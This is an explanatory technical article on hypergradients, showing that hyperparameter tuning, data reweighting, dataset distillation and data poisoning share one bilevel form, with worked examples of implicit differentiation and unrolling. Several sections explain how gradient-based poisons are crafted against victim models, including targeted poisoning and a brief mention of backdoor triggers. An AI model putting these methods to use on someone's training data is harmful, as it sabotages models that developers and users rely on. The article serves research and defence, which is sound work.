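# Hypergradients in data poisoning, hyperparameter optimization, data reweighting and dataset distillation

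## The nested problem behind four tasks

A hypergradient is the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to some ingredient of its training, such as a setting of the training algorithm, the weight on one example, or the pixels of one image. Its sign and size show how a small change to that ingredient would affect the model's performance. Researchers use hypergradients to tune hyperparameters, to weight training data, to compress a dataset into a few synthetic examples, and to poison a dataset so that models trained on it fail. Despite their different aims, all four tasks have the same mathematical form, an optimization problem with the ordinary training of a model nested inside it.

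### Training, and a second problem around it

A model such as an image classifier contains a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters $w$. A training loss $L(w)$ measures how wrong the model's outputs are, on average, over a set of training examples. Training lowers that loss in small steps, each one against the gradient (the direction of steepest increase):

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla_w L(w_t)$$

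The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of a step. A training run repeats this step thousands of times, usually computing each gradient on a small batch of examples. It takes the examples and the learning rate as given.

Now collect some of those givens into a variable $z$ and ask which $z$ would have been best. The loss becomes $L(w, z)$, training returns parameters $w^*(z)$ that depend on $z$, and a second function $F$ scores the result:

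$$\min_z \ (\text{or } \max_z) \quad F(w^*(z)) \qquad \text{where} \qquad w^*(z) = \arg\min_w L(w, z)$$

This is a bilevel problem in which training is the inner problem, $z$ is the outer variable and $F$ is the outer objective. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) traces the form to economics, where von Stackelberg in 1934 modelled a leader who moves first and a follower who optimizes in response. In machine learning, the training run corresponds to the follower's optimization.

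A toy case shows the structure. Suppose the model is a single number $w$, the training data are two measurements, 2 and 10, and the loss is $z_1(w-2)^2 + z_2(w-10)^2$. The minimizer is the weighted average, so equal weights of 1 give $w^* = 6$. Suppose also that a trusted measurement is 4, and let $F = (w^* - 4)^2$, which is 4 here. Differentiating through the average gives $dF/dz_1 = -8$ and $dF/dz_2 = +8$, so someone who wants a better estimate would raise the weight on the 2 and lower the weight on the 10. Someone who wants a worse estimate and can tamper with the second measurement needs the derivative of $F$ with respect to that measurement. It is $+2$, so the tamperer would increase the 10.

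Real models have no such closed formula for $w^*(z)$, so testing each value of $z$ requires a full training run. An engineer can try a few hundred settings of two numbers this way but can't test a million pixel values one at a time, which makes it worth computing a derivative that covers all of them at once.

The template simplifies training by treating $w^*(z)$ as an exact minimizer of the loss. Engineers rarely train neural networks to an exact minimum, and some choices of $z$, such as the learning rate, do not appear in the loss but change the path that training takes. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the inner result as whatever parameters the training algorithm returns when it runs with $z$. This broader definition is the safest reading of $w^*(z)$, although some methods of differentiation require an exact minimum.

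The derivative $dF/dz$ goes by several names. Liao and colleagues call it the hypergradient. Engstrom and colleagues call it the metagradient, with $z$ as the "metaparameters", and list "hyper-gradient" and "outer gradient" as synonyms. The poisoning literature also uses "back-gradient descent", a name that *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) takes from a 2017 attack by Muñoz-González and others. Strictly, that name refers to the procedure of running several steps of inner training and then backpropagating the outer loss through them.

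### Filling in the template

Hyperparameters are the settings an engineer fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small). In hyperparameter optimization, $z$ holds these settings, and the goal is to minimize $F$, the loss on validation examples held out of training. Engstrom and colleagues let $z$ be a learning-rate schedule for a small image classifier, described by evenly spaced points with straight lines between them. Starting from a flat schedule, they took 50 hypergradient steps and reached a schedule that matched the best of more than 1,000 from a grid search. They still advise against the method for tuning a handful of well-studied settings, and point out that a grid search can run in parallel while hypergradient steps must run in sequence.

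Data reweighting puts a weight $z_i$ on the loss of each training example and again minimizes validation loss. In the usual benchmark, "data hypercleaning", experimenters randomly scramble some of the training labels, keep a clean validation set, and look for weights between 0 and 1 that suppress the mislabelled examples. In data selection, $z_i$ is a whole number that counts how often example $i$ appears. Engstrom and colleagues optimized 270,679 such counts to pick fine-tuning data for the language model Gemma-2B. They saw signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising because they fitted so many counts to a handful of target samples, and $F$ only estimates what the curator cares about. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) cites a much larger application, ScaleBiO, which reweights language-model training data at the scale of billions of tokens.

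In dataset distillation, $z$ is the training set, a small synthetic dataset chosen so that a model trained on it alone has a low loss on the original data. However, *Iteration Complexity of Frank-Wolfe and Its Variants for Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses "data distillation" for choosing weights on real examples under a fixed total, which is reweighting by the definitions above.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Here $z$ is that subset, and its permitted size is the poisoning budget. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by whether the attacker alters labels, inputs or both.

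Poisoners pursue two quite different outer objectives. Availability poisoning, also called indiscriminate or untargeted poisoning, maximizes the model's average loss on fresh data. Engstrom and colleagues changed 1,000 of 40,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and cut test accuracy from 92% to 78%. Targeted poisoning picks a particular input $x^t$ and a wrong answer $y^{adv}$ and *minimizes* the loss of the trained model on that pair, so the attacker descends just as a tuner does. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of an attack on speech recognition that changes how a system hears one person's utterance of one digit. The distinction matters for defence, because an availability attack shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, as NIST notes. A targeted attack can leave those figures almost untouched. (Backdoor poisoning, a relative of the targeted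 kind, makes the model misbehave whenever an input contains a trigger pattern, so the attacker must also tamper with inputs at test time.)

| Task | Outer variable $z$ | Size of $z$ | Direction | Constraints | Who runs the real inner training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter optimization | Training settings | Two numbers for learning rate and weight decay; up to one per training step for a schedule | Minimize validation loss | Sensible ranges | The tuner |
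| Data reweighting | Weights or counts for examples or sources | One per example or source, e.g. 270,679 | Minimize validation loss | Weights from 0 to 1, or whole counts; sometimes a fixed total | Usually the data curator |
| Dataset distillation | An entire synthetic training set | Every input value, e.g. 30,720 for ten 32×32 colour images | Minimize loss on the original data | Number of synthetic examples | The distiller, then anyone who uses the set |
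| Availability poisoning | The poisoned examples | Every value the attacker may alter, e.g. about 3 million pixel values for 1,000 images | Maximize average test loss | Budget; valid inputs; sometimes a harmless look | The victim |
| Targeted poisoning | The poisoned examples | As above, usually for few examples | Minimize loss on the attacker's chosen answer | Budget; usually correct labels and small changes | The victim |

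The four tasks appear together in one table less often than their similar algebra would suggest. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, groups selecting, reweighting and compressing data into one family, but lists poisoning among the defects of training data. By contrast, Liao and colleagues apply one hypergradient method to both example weights and poisons, changing little beyond the definitions of $z$ and $F$.

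### What the formula hides

Every row of the table uses the symbol $w^*(z)$, but only some of the people listed can compute it. A tuner controls both levels of the problem. If the hypergradient points the wrong way, the tuner retrains with the proposed settings, sees a worse validation score and discards the settings, having wasted only computing time.

For a poisoner, $w^*(z)$ is the result of someone else's training run. The attacker has to guess the architecture, the order of the data and the random starting point, compute hypergradients on a proxy model, and hope the poisons also work on the victim's model. NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows, from white-box (full knowledge of the system) to black-box (next to none). Engstrom and colleagues altered the training procedure to get useful hypergradients, for instance by replacing one kind of pooling layer with another.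 When they used the finished poisons in an unaltered version of the same training, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a loss of about 10 points, compared with 14 in the altered version. The poisons therefore lost only some of their effect, though this was a mild test because the victim's network was still closely related to the attacker's.

A data curator can be in between, knowing the inner problem exactly but unable to change it. In DataComp, a public competition in choosing training data, the organizers fix the learning algorithm in advance and the entrants choose only the examples.

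The constraints matter as much as the objective. A distiller's examples supply every gradient of the inner training run, whereas a poisoner with a 2.5% budget has to counteract the 97.5% of the data that is clean. Engstrom and colleagues remark that even reducing accuracy by more than the budget has proved hard, so the budget is a useful benchmark for an attack's effect. Liao and colleagues' results are modest by that standard. With a 3% budget, their attack lowered the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for simply flipping labels.

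Poisoning settings also differ in what a poison may look like. In their experiment, Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker change an image's label and required only that its pixel values stay in the valid range. Even this weak constraint can limit an attack. Under it, Gradient Cancelling, the strongest earlier attack, lowered the model's accuracy by less than one point, and the researchers attribute the larger drop in the original work to the lack of such a constraint. Stricter settings require each poison to stay close to a genuine example, or prevent the attacker from choosing labels. NIST calls the latter clean-label poisoning and gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures determine their labels. Success rates from different settings are comparable only if these conditions match.

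### Unlearnable examples

Unlearnable examples have the form of an availability attack but are seen as a way to protect data. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people stop companies from training on photos scraped from the internet by adding faint noise to each image before uploading it. The noise is limited to 8/255 of the pixel range so that the picture looks normal to people, but it makes the picture useless for training. Like a poisoner, the photo's owner cannot interfere with training, see the rest of the dataset or revise the image later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, state the goal as a bilevel problem: find the small perturbation that most increases the error on clean test data of a model trained on the perturbed set. This is availability poisoning in which up to 100% of the training data can be perturbed.

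Huang and colleagues avoided solving that problem directly by choosing noise that *lowers* the training loss. They alternated between updating the noise and briefly training the network, so that each image seems already learned and contributes almost nothing to the gradient. With this error-minimizing noise added to every CIFAR-10 training image, a standard network's test accuracy fell from about 95% to 19.93%, where guessing would give 10%. In a comparison by Liao and colleagues, the noise lowered accuracy to 33% in under half an hour, while their hypergradient method, which addresses the full bilevel problem, took 3.8 hours to lower it to 42%.

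The protection has limits. In tests by Huang and colleagues, adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately hard variants of its inputs, recovered 79% accuracy. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced noise designed to withstand this training. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) found that models could still use protected images to learn other tasks, such as dividing a scene into its parts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed protective techniques in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* and found little evidence of any kind from outside controlled benchmarks.

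The terminology doesn't settle what counts as an attack, because researchers in each literature assign the roles to suit their own purposes. Huang and colleagues call the person who perturbs the data the "defender". Zhang and colleagues call that person the "protector" and whoever runs the unwanted training the "adversary". Li and colleagues classify methods that make protected data learnable again as "attacks".

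Li and colleagues distinguish unlearnable data, which are intended to protect, from poisons, which are intended to sabotage. They concede that the same technique can count as an attack, depending on who uses it and where, and they warn of anti-competitive uses. Goldblum and colleagues describe one such use, a proposal for social media companies to perturb their users' images before posting them so that competitors cannot train on them. The company would benefit from altering photos that belong to its users. Intent is a weak test in such a case, and it cannot be determined from the perturbed files.

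A more useful test compares the trained model with the one its developer would have had without the owner's data. When Huang and colleagues added noise to 40% of the training set, accuracy was 93.1%, against 92.6% for a model trained on the clean 60% alone. A poisoner who controlled 40% of the data and lowered the victim's accuracy by two points would call that a failure, but it is nearly perfect for the owner of the photos, since the model gained only half a point from them. The harm was also narrow in their face-recognition experiment, where the system recognized 50 protected people 16% of the time and the other 10,525 people 86% of the time. This kind of noise keeps the developer from benefiting from the owner's data and leaves everyone else's data usable.

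Protective research has begun to produce perturbations that push a model's accuracy below that baseline. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) presents as an advantage that its method, with 10% to 30% of the data protected, yields slightly lower accuracy than clean training (apparently on the unprotected portion alone). A developer with such a model would have done better not to use the protected images. Whether the developer has a grievance depends on whether they had any right to those images, and the bilevel problem has no term for that right.

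## The hypergradient and two exact ways to compute it

In all four tasks the outer variable $z$ affects the score $F$ by way of the trained parameters. The chain rule writes this as

$$\frac{dF}{dz} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial z} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial w}\,\frac{dw^*}{dz}$$

*Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) calls the first term the direct gradient and the second the indirect gradient. The direct gradient is usually zero. Weight decay, for instance, appears in the training loss but not in the validation loss, so it can affect the validation loss only through the parameters.

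In the indirect gradient, $\partial F/\partial w$ is an ordinary gradient that any deep-learning library computes in one backward pass. The other factor, $dw^*/dz$, is harder to compute because it records how every trained parameter would shift if any entry of $z$ changed. For a network with a million parameters and a poisoner who controls 3 million pixel values, it is a matrix of 3 trillion numbers. Implicit differentiation derives it from a condition that holds where training ends, and unrolling derives it from the steps that training took.

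### A model with one parameter

Both methods are easier to follow on an example small enough to check by hand. Let the model be a single number $w$, fitted to three data points $x = (1, 2, 6)$ with example weights $a_i$ and weight decay $\lambda$:

$$L = \tfrac12 \sum_i a_i (w - x_i)^2 + \tfrac12 \lambda w^2$$

With every $a_i = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the minimizer is $w^* = \sum a_i x_i / (\sum a_i + \lambda) = 9/4 = 2.25$. Suppose the right answer is 2, so $w^*$ is 0.25 too high, and let $F = \tfrac12 (w^* - 2)^2$.

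### Differentiating the zero-gradient condition

At an exact minimum the gradient of the training loss is zero. Change $z$ a little and retrain, and the gradient is zero again at the new minimum. So the equation $\nabla_w L(w^*(z), z) = 0$ holds for every nearby $z$, and both sides of it have the same derivative:

$$H\,\frac{dw^*}{dz} + M = 0 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{dw^*}{dz} = -H^{-1} M$$

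$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. It measures curvature, or how steeply the loss rises when the parameters leave the minimum. $M$ holds the mixed second derivatives, once in $w$ and once in $z$, and measures how much slope a change in $z$ creates at the old minimum. The parameters then have to move until the slope is gone. In a steep valley that is a short way, and in a flat one it is long, which is why $M$ meets the *inverse* of $H$. With no direct gradient, the hypergradient is

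$$\frac{dF}{dz} = -\,(\nabla_w F)^\top H^{-1} M$$

In the example, $H = \sum a_i + \lambda = 4$ and $\nabla_w F = w^* - 2 = 0.25$. Only $M$ depends on the task.

| Task | Outer variable | $M$ | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | each $x_i$ | $-1$ | $0.0625$ |
| Reweighting | $a_1$ | $w^* - 1 = 1.25$ | $-0.078$ |
| Reweighting | $a_2$ | $w^* - 2 = 0.25$ | $-0.016$ |
| Reweighting | $a_3$ | $w^* - 6 = -3.75$ | $0.234$ |
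| Hyperparameter tuning | $\lambda$ | $w^* = 2.25$ | $-0.141$ |

Every row contains the same error, $w^* - 2$, and the same inverse Hessian, $1/4$. An availability poisoner raises any of the data points to increase $F$. A curator lowers the weight on the 6, and a weight of 0.75 makes $w^*$ exactly 2. A tuner gets the same result by raising $\lambda$ to 1.5. A targeted poisoner who wants the model to return 3 would instead minimize $\tfrac12 (w^* - 3)^2$, which replaces the error 0.25 with $-0.75$ and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

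Distillation discards the three points and trains on one synthetic point $s$ with weight 1. The Hessian is then $1 + \lambda = 2$, the model is $w^* = s/2$, and the hypergradient is $(s/2 - 2)/2$. The hypergradient is zero at $s = 4$, where $w^* = 2$. The value 4 is neither in the data nor equal to the data's average of 3. It is twice the right answer because weight decay pulls a model trained on one point halfway to zero. Distilled images can look odd for the same reason, since each has to produce the right model under a particular training procedure, whether or not it resembles a real picture.

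### Avoiding the inverse

For a network with $p$ parameters, computing and inverting the Hessian takes time proportional to $p^3$ and memory proportional to $p^2$. With a million parameters, the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries and takes up about four terabytes in single precision. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives these time and memory requirements as the reason earlier gradient-based poisoning attacks had not targeted neural networks.

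Multiplying in a different order avoids most of this computation. We first solve $Hv = \nabla_w F$ for the vector $v$, then compute $-v^\top M$, without forming $H^{-1}$ or the huge matrix $dw^*/dz$. The vector $v$ does not depend on the choice of outer variable, so one solution serves for data points, weights and hyperparameters. In the example, $v = 0.25/4 = 0.0625$, and each hypergradient in the table is $-0.0625\,M$.

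Solving for $v$ takes only products of $H$ with a vector, and these are cheap. Since $H$ is the derivative of the gradient, its product with a vector $u$ is the rate at which the gradient changes in the direction $u$:

$$Hu \approx \frac{\nabla_w L(w + hu) - \nabla_w L(w)}{h} \quad \text{for small } h$$

Automatic differentiation gives the same product without the approximation, using about as much compute as one more gradient. The method of conjugate gradients then finds $v$ by minimizing $\tfrac12 v^\top H v - v^\top \nabla_w F$, whose minimum lies where $Hv = \nabla_w F$. Each iteration uses one Hessian-vector product and moves in a direction that doesn't undo earlier progress. An exact answer can take $p$ iterations, but Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, point out that far fewer usually give a good approximation.

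An alternative is the Neumann series, $H^{-1} = \eta \sum_k (I - \eta H)^k$, which also needs one Hessian-vector product per term. With $\eta = 0.1$, the example gives $0.1 + 0.06 + 0.036 + \dots = 0.25$. Lorraine and colleagues compared the two solvers on a small linear network, where they could compute the true hypergradient. The Neumann series eventually gave a more accurate direction, but the conjugate gradient estimate was always closer in distance to the true hypergradient.

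Both solvers have trouble when the loss is steep in some directions and almost flat in others, as it commonly is in neural networks. Each term of the Neumann series then removes very little of the error in the flat directions. Conjugate gradients is guaranteed to work only if the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction, as Liao and colleagues note. *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (Blondel, Berthet and colleagues, 2021) proves that when training stops short of the true minimizer, the error in $dw^*/dz$ is at most a constant times the remaining distance to it. The constant grows with the inverse square of the smallest curvature, so the bound is weak when the loss is nearly flat.

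### Influence functions

When $z$ is the weight on one training example, the implicit formula is an influence function. Statisticians developed these in the 1970s to find out how much a fitted model owes to a single observation, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$, then $M$ is simply $\nabla_w \ell_i$, and the effect of extra weight on the loss at a test point is

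$$-\,\nabla_w \ell_{\text{test}}^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_w \ell_i$$

This is a hypergradient, but curators and people using influence functions apply it differently. A curator takes a small step in $z$, retrains and evaluates the formula again. Someone using an influence function evaluates it once, at an existing model, and extrapolates to a large change such as deleting a training point. In the example, deleting the 6 means lowering $a_3$ from 1 to 0. The formula predicts that $w^*$ falls from 2.25 to 1.31, and it actually falls to 1. The prediction for $F$ is much worse. The formula predicts a drop of 0.234, but $F$ rises by 0.469 because $w^*$ moves past 2, where $F$ is smallest, and ends up farther from it than it started.

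Koh and Liang found a close match between predicted and actual effects for logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation was 0.86. To get this result, they used damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal of $H$ to make it invertible. They also retrained from the existing parameters rather than from scratch, which matters a lot.

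They also used the formula for poisoning, with the pixels of a training image as $z$. This time they retrained the model and recomputed the hypergradient after each step. They attacked 591 test images separately and flipped the model's prediction on 335 of them, each time by changing one of the 1,800 training images. The change was so small that it disappears when the image is rounded to 8 bits. However, they retrained only the top layer of the network, which makes the inner problem a logistic regression, for which the theory holds.

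In full neural networks, influence functions often predict poorly the effect of removing an example and retraining. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the discrepancy into five parts. Errors in the linear extrapolation and in solving for $v$ were small. Nearly all of the discrepancy came from three mismatches between the formula and the experiment: the formula describes retraining from the current parameters rather than from a random start, damping keeps the parameters near their current values, and the network had not converged. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, roughly the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's other predictions the same.

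They suggest that this quantity is adequate for finding mislabelled examples and for crafting poisons. That seems right for mislabelled examples, but for poisons it depends on how the victim trains. The formula roughly describes what happens when the victim briefly fine-tunes a known model, but it poorly predicts what happens when the victim trains from scratch.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, reach a similar limit with a different argument. They prove that, even if the loss is not convex, a small change in the data produces a nearby point with zero gradient as long as $H$ is invertible where training stopped. However, a new training run is not guaranteed to end up at that point. They also found that predictions become less accurate as retraining continues, so they recommend relying on them only for a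 limited number of fine-tuning steps.

Invertibility is itself a strong assumption. In their image classifier, the most negative curvature was about $-5$, while the regularization was about $10^{-4}$, so damping strong enough to remove the negative curvature would dominate the original problem. A common remedy is to replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative curvature, and damp that instead. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) does this for language models. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes the original form as performing poorly in practice.

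### Unrolling the training run

Unrolling makes no use of a minimum. It treats training as a computer program and differentiates the program. Let $s_t$ be the state after $t$ steps, meaning the parameters plus whatever else the optimizer remembers, such as a running average of past gradients. Each step turns one state into the next,

$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z), \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1$$

and $F$ scores the final state $s_T$. Write $A_t$ for the derivative of the final score with respect to the state at step $t$. At the end of training, $A_T$ is the ordinary gradient of $F$. Before that, a disturbance at step $t$ reaches the score only through step $t+1$, which gives a recurrence that runs backwards:

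$$A_t = A_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}$$

The outer variable enters at every step, so the hypergradient adds up its effects:

$$\frac{dF}{dz} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z}$$

This is backpropagation with training steps in place of layers. For plain gradient descent, $\partial h_t/\partial s_t = I - \eta H_t$ and $\partial h_t/\partial z = -\eta M_t$, where $H_t$ and $M_t$ are the matrices from the implicit formula, evaluated at step $t$. The computation again needs only products of these matrices with vectors.

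In the one-parameter model, gradient descent from $w_0 = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$ has the update $w_{t+1} = w_t - 0.1(4w_t - 9)$. Three steps move the parameter from 0 to 0.9, then 1.44, then 1.764. The backward pass starts from $A_3 = 1.764 - 2 = -0.236$ and multiplies it by $1 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.6$ at each step.

| Step $t$ | $w_t$ | $A_{t+1}$ | Part of $dF/dx_i$ | Part of $dF/d\lambda$ | Part of $dF/d\eta$ |
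|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | $-0.236$ | $-0.024$ | $0.034$ | $-0.765$ |
| 1 | 0.9 | $-0.142$ | $-0.014$ | $0.013$ | $-0.765$ |
| 0 | 0 | $-0.085$ | $-0.008$ | $0$ | $-0.765$ |
| Total | | | $-0.046$ | $0.047$ | $-2.294$ |

The hypergradients for the data and for $\lambda$ have the opposite signs from those given by implicit differentiation. This is because the model is still below 2 after three steps, so raising a data point helps, whereas the fully trained model is above 2, so raising one makes it worse. Both methods are exact, but implicit differentiation applies to the minimizer and unrolling applies to the actual training run. If the run continues, the first two totals approach 0.0625 and $-0.141$, the values in the earlier table. Lorraine and colleagues prove more generally that unrolling $i$ steps around a minimum gives the same result as a Neumann series cut off after $i$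 terms, and that in the limit it recovers the implicit formula.

TracIn, an influence estimator from 2020, omits the factor $I - \eta H_t$. It adds up the direct effect of a data point at each step but, as Schioppa and colleagues point out, leaves out how each effect changes the steps that follow. In the example, this amounts to replacing 0.6 with 1, so the estimated effect of a data point on $w$ would grow by 0.1 at every step without limit, while the true effect levels off at 0.25.

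### The cost of remembering

The backward pass needs the states in reverse order because $H_t$ and $M_t$ both depend on $w_t$. The simplest way to provide them is to save every state during training, but this can take a lot of memory. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, considered a network whose parameters fill one gigabyte and change tens of thousands of times, so its history would fill tens of terabytes. Differentiating the whole program naively takes even more memory, because the software also keeps the intermediate results of every operation within each step. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this takes terabytes even for a toy model of handwritten digits.

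Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, avoid the history by differentiating in the other direction. They carry the matrix $D_t = ds_t/dz$ along with training and update it at each step:

$$D_{t+1} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\,D_t + \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z}$$

Forward differentiation doesn't require keeping old states, and the hypergradient is available at every step, so a tuner can adjust the settings while training continues. However, $D_t$ has one column for each entry of $z$, which is manageable for a learning rate and a momentum setting but impractical for a million pixels. Even a separate learning rate for each step makes the matrix large. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (2020) has several steps share a learning rate, mainly to keep the hypergradient from degrading,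 though this also shrinks the matrix. Forward differentiation therefore suits hyperparameter tuning, while poisoning, distillation and most data curation need the backward pass and some way to recover old states. One option is to save a few states and rerun training from them, as Engstrom and colleagues do with their algorithm REPLAY.

### Running training backwards

Maclaurin and colleagues tried to recover the old states by reversing the optimizer. They used gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a velocity $u$ and lets it decay by a factor $\gamma$ at each step:

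$$u_{t+1} = \gamma u_t - (1-\gamma)\,\nabla_w L(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,u_{t+1}$$

The backward pass starts from the final parameters and velocity. At each step, it subtracts $\eta\,u_{t+1}$ from the current parameters to recover the previous ones, then computes the gradient there to recover the previous velocity. It can therefore rebuild each state when needed instead of storing it.

This is exact in theory, but on a computer it "fails utterly", in the paper's words. Each forward step multiplies the velocity by $\gamma$ and rounds off the last digits. Each backward step divides by $\gamma$ and magnifies the rounding error. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a thousand steps magnify it by more than $10^{45}$. Higher precision would only postpone the problem, because training is supposed to bring many different starting points to the same good solution, which destroys the information about where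 it started. In the one-parameter model, once $w$ has settled at 2.25 to the last stored digit, the gradient is zero and a reversed run stays at 2.25.

They fix this by saving exactly the digits that each multiplication discards. They store parameters and velocities as integers and keep the remainders in a compact buffer. At $\gamma = 0.9$, each step discards about 0.15 bits per number, so the buffer takes 1/200 of the memory of a full history. At $\gamma = 0.98$, it takes about 1/1000. The memory still grows with the length of training, but far more slowly.

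Plain gradient descent is harder to reverse because undoing a step requires the gradient at the point being recovered. Muñoz-González and colleagues list it among the reversible procedures, but their algorithm uses the gradient at the later point, which is only approximately right. Applied to the three-step run above, it goes back from 1.764 to 0.92, when the true starting point was 0. Their attack still almost doubled the error rate of a digit classifier with poisons making up less than 6% of the training data, so a rough hypergradient can evidently be enough for poisoning. Engstrom and colleagues chose not to rely on reversal, partly because ordinary stochastic gradient descent does not allow it and partly because of the numerical trouble.

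### What each method can reach

Implicit differentiation cannot tune a learning rate, because the zero-gradient condition doesn't contain one. Multiplying the condition by $\eta$ doesn't help, since $\eta$ cancels. The resulting hypergradient of zero is correct for the one-parameter model, where every learning rate for which training converges leads to 2.25. But a neural network has many minima, and the learning rate helps determine which one training finds. Implicit differentiation misses this effect, while unrolling captures it. Maclaurin and colleagues used unrolling to tune 800 learning rates at once, with separate values for the weights and biases of each of four layers at each of 100 steps. They could have optimized the starting parameters too, but chose not to because, with all learning rates at zero, the outer problem would become ordinary training on the validation set.

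When its assumptions hold, implicit differentiation needs no more memory for a long training run than for a short one. Lorraine and colleagues used it to set a separate weight decay for each of the more than 50 million parameters of an image classifier, which then fit a small validation set perfectly but did much worse on test data. Implicit differentiation also works with any solver, including one whose steps can't be differentiated. Blondel and colleagues used it to compute how packed particles shift when their diameters change. Unrolling typically failed to converge on this problem because the simulation's optimizer makes discontinuous jumps. On a convex distillation problem, a logistic regression trained on ten synthetic digits, they found implicit differentiation four times faster than unrolling.

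The implicit formula is also more accurate than unrolling for the same amount of training, if the goal is the derivative at the minimizer. After three steps in the example, the implicit formula evaluated at $w = 1.764$ gives $dw^*/d\lambda = -0.441$, while the true value is $-0.5625$. Unrolling gives $-0.198$, an error three times as large, and at step 10 its error is nearly eight times that of the implicit formula. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, explain why the unrolled derivative can first move away from its limit while the parameters steadily approach theirs. In the one-parameter model, when training starts from $w_0 = 10$, the derivative goes from 0 to $-1$ and then $-1.29$ before it turns back towards $-0.5625$. This happens because the early derivatives are computed at parameters far from the solution, and their influence takes time to die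 out. Leaving the early steps out of the derivative reduces the problem but introduces other errors.

For neural networks, it is usually better to differentiate through the training run itself, since the run produces the model. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom tested this on the quantity that influence functions were meant to estimate. They unrolled training to get the derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight on every training example. One such derivative can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which builds on MAGIC, describes MAGIC's predictions as near-perfect. They are much better than those of the implicit version, which suggests that influence functions have done poorly in deep learning more because they ignore the path of training than because they extrapolate from a derivative.

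However, an unrolled derivative is specific to one training run, with one random initialization and one data order. Maclaurin and colleagues drew a new random seed for every hypergradient so that their learning rates would not depend on one particular initialization. A poisoner has more reason to do the same, because the victim will train with a different seed.

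## How hypergradient methods moved between the fields

Data poisoning researchers took unrolling from hyperparameter researchers in 2017 and acknowledged the source. Both groups were already using implicit differentiation by 2012, and they seem to have arrived at it separately.

### Two routes to implicit differentiation

Bengio (2000), in *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters*, proposed choosing hyperparameters by following a gradient instead of by trial and error. When the training loss is quadratic, training amounts to solving a system of linear equations, and Bengio backpropagated through the Cholesky decomposition used to solve it. For other losses, Bengio used the implicit function theorem, which gives the formula derived in the previous section. Lorraine and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Larsen and others that had already used the theorem to tune regularization.

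Data poisoning researchers came to the same formula from computer security. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Until then, researchers had studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors. Biggio and his co-authors assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data. They called knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, and suggested that a real attacker could gather substitute data from the same source.

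Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the approach to any learner with a convex training loss. Some of these learners minimize their loss under constraints, so the gradient need not be zero at the solution. Mei and Zhu therefore differentiated the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which generalize the zero-gradient condition to constrained problems. Their attacker has no poisoning budget in the usual sense. It may alter every example in the training set $D_0$, but only in values that vary continuously, such as input features, and not in class labels. It minimizes the sum of two terms:

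$$R(w^*(D)) + E(D, D_0)$$

The risk $R$ measures how far the trained model is from the one the attacker wants, and the effort $E$ measures how much the attacker changed the data.

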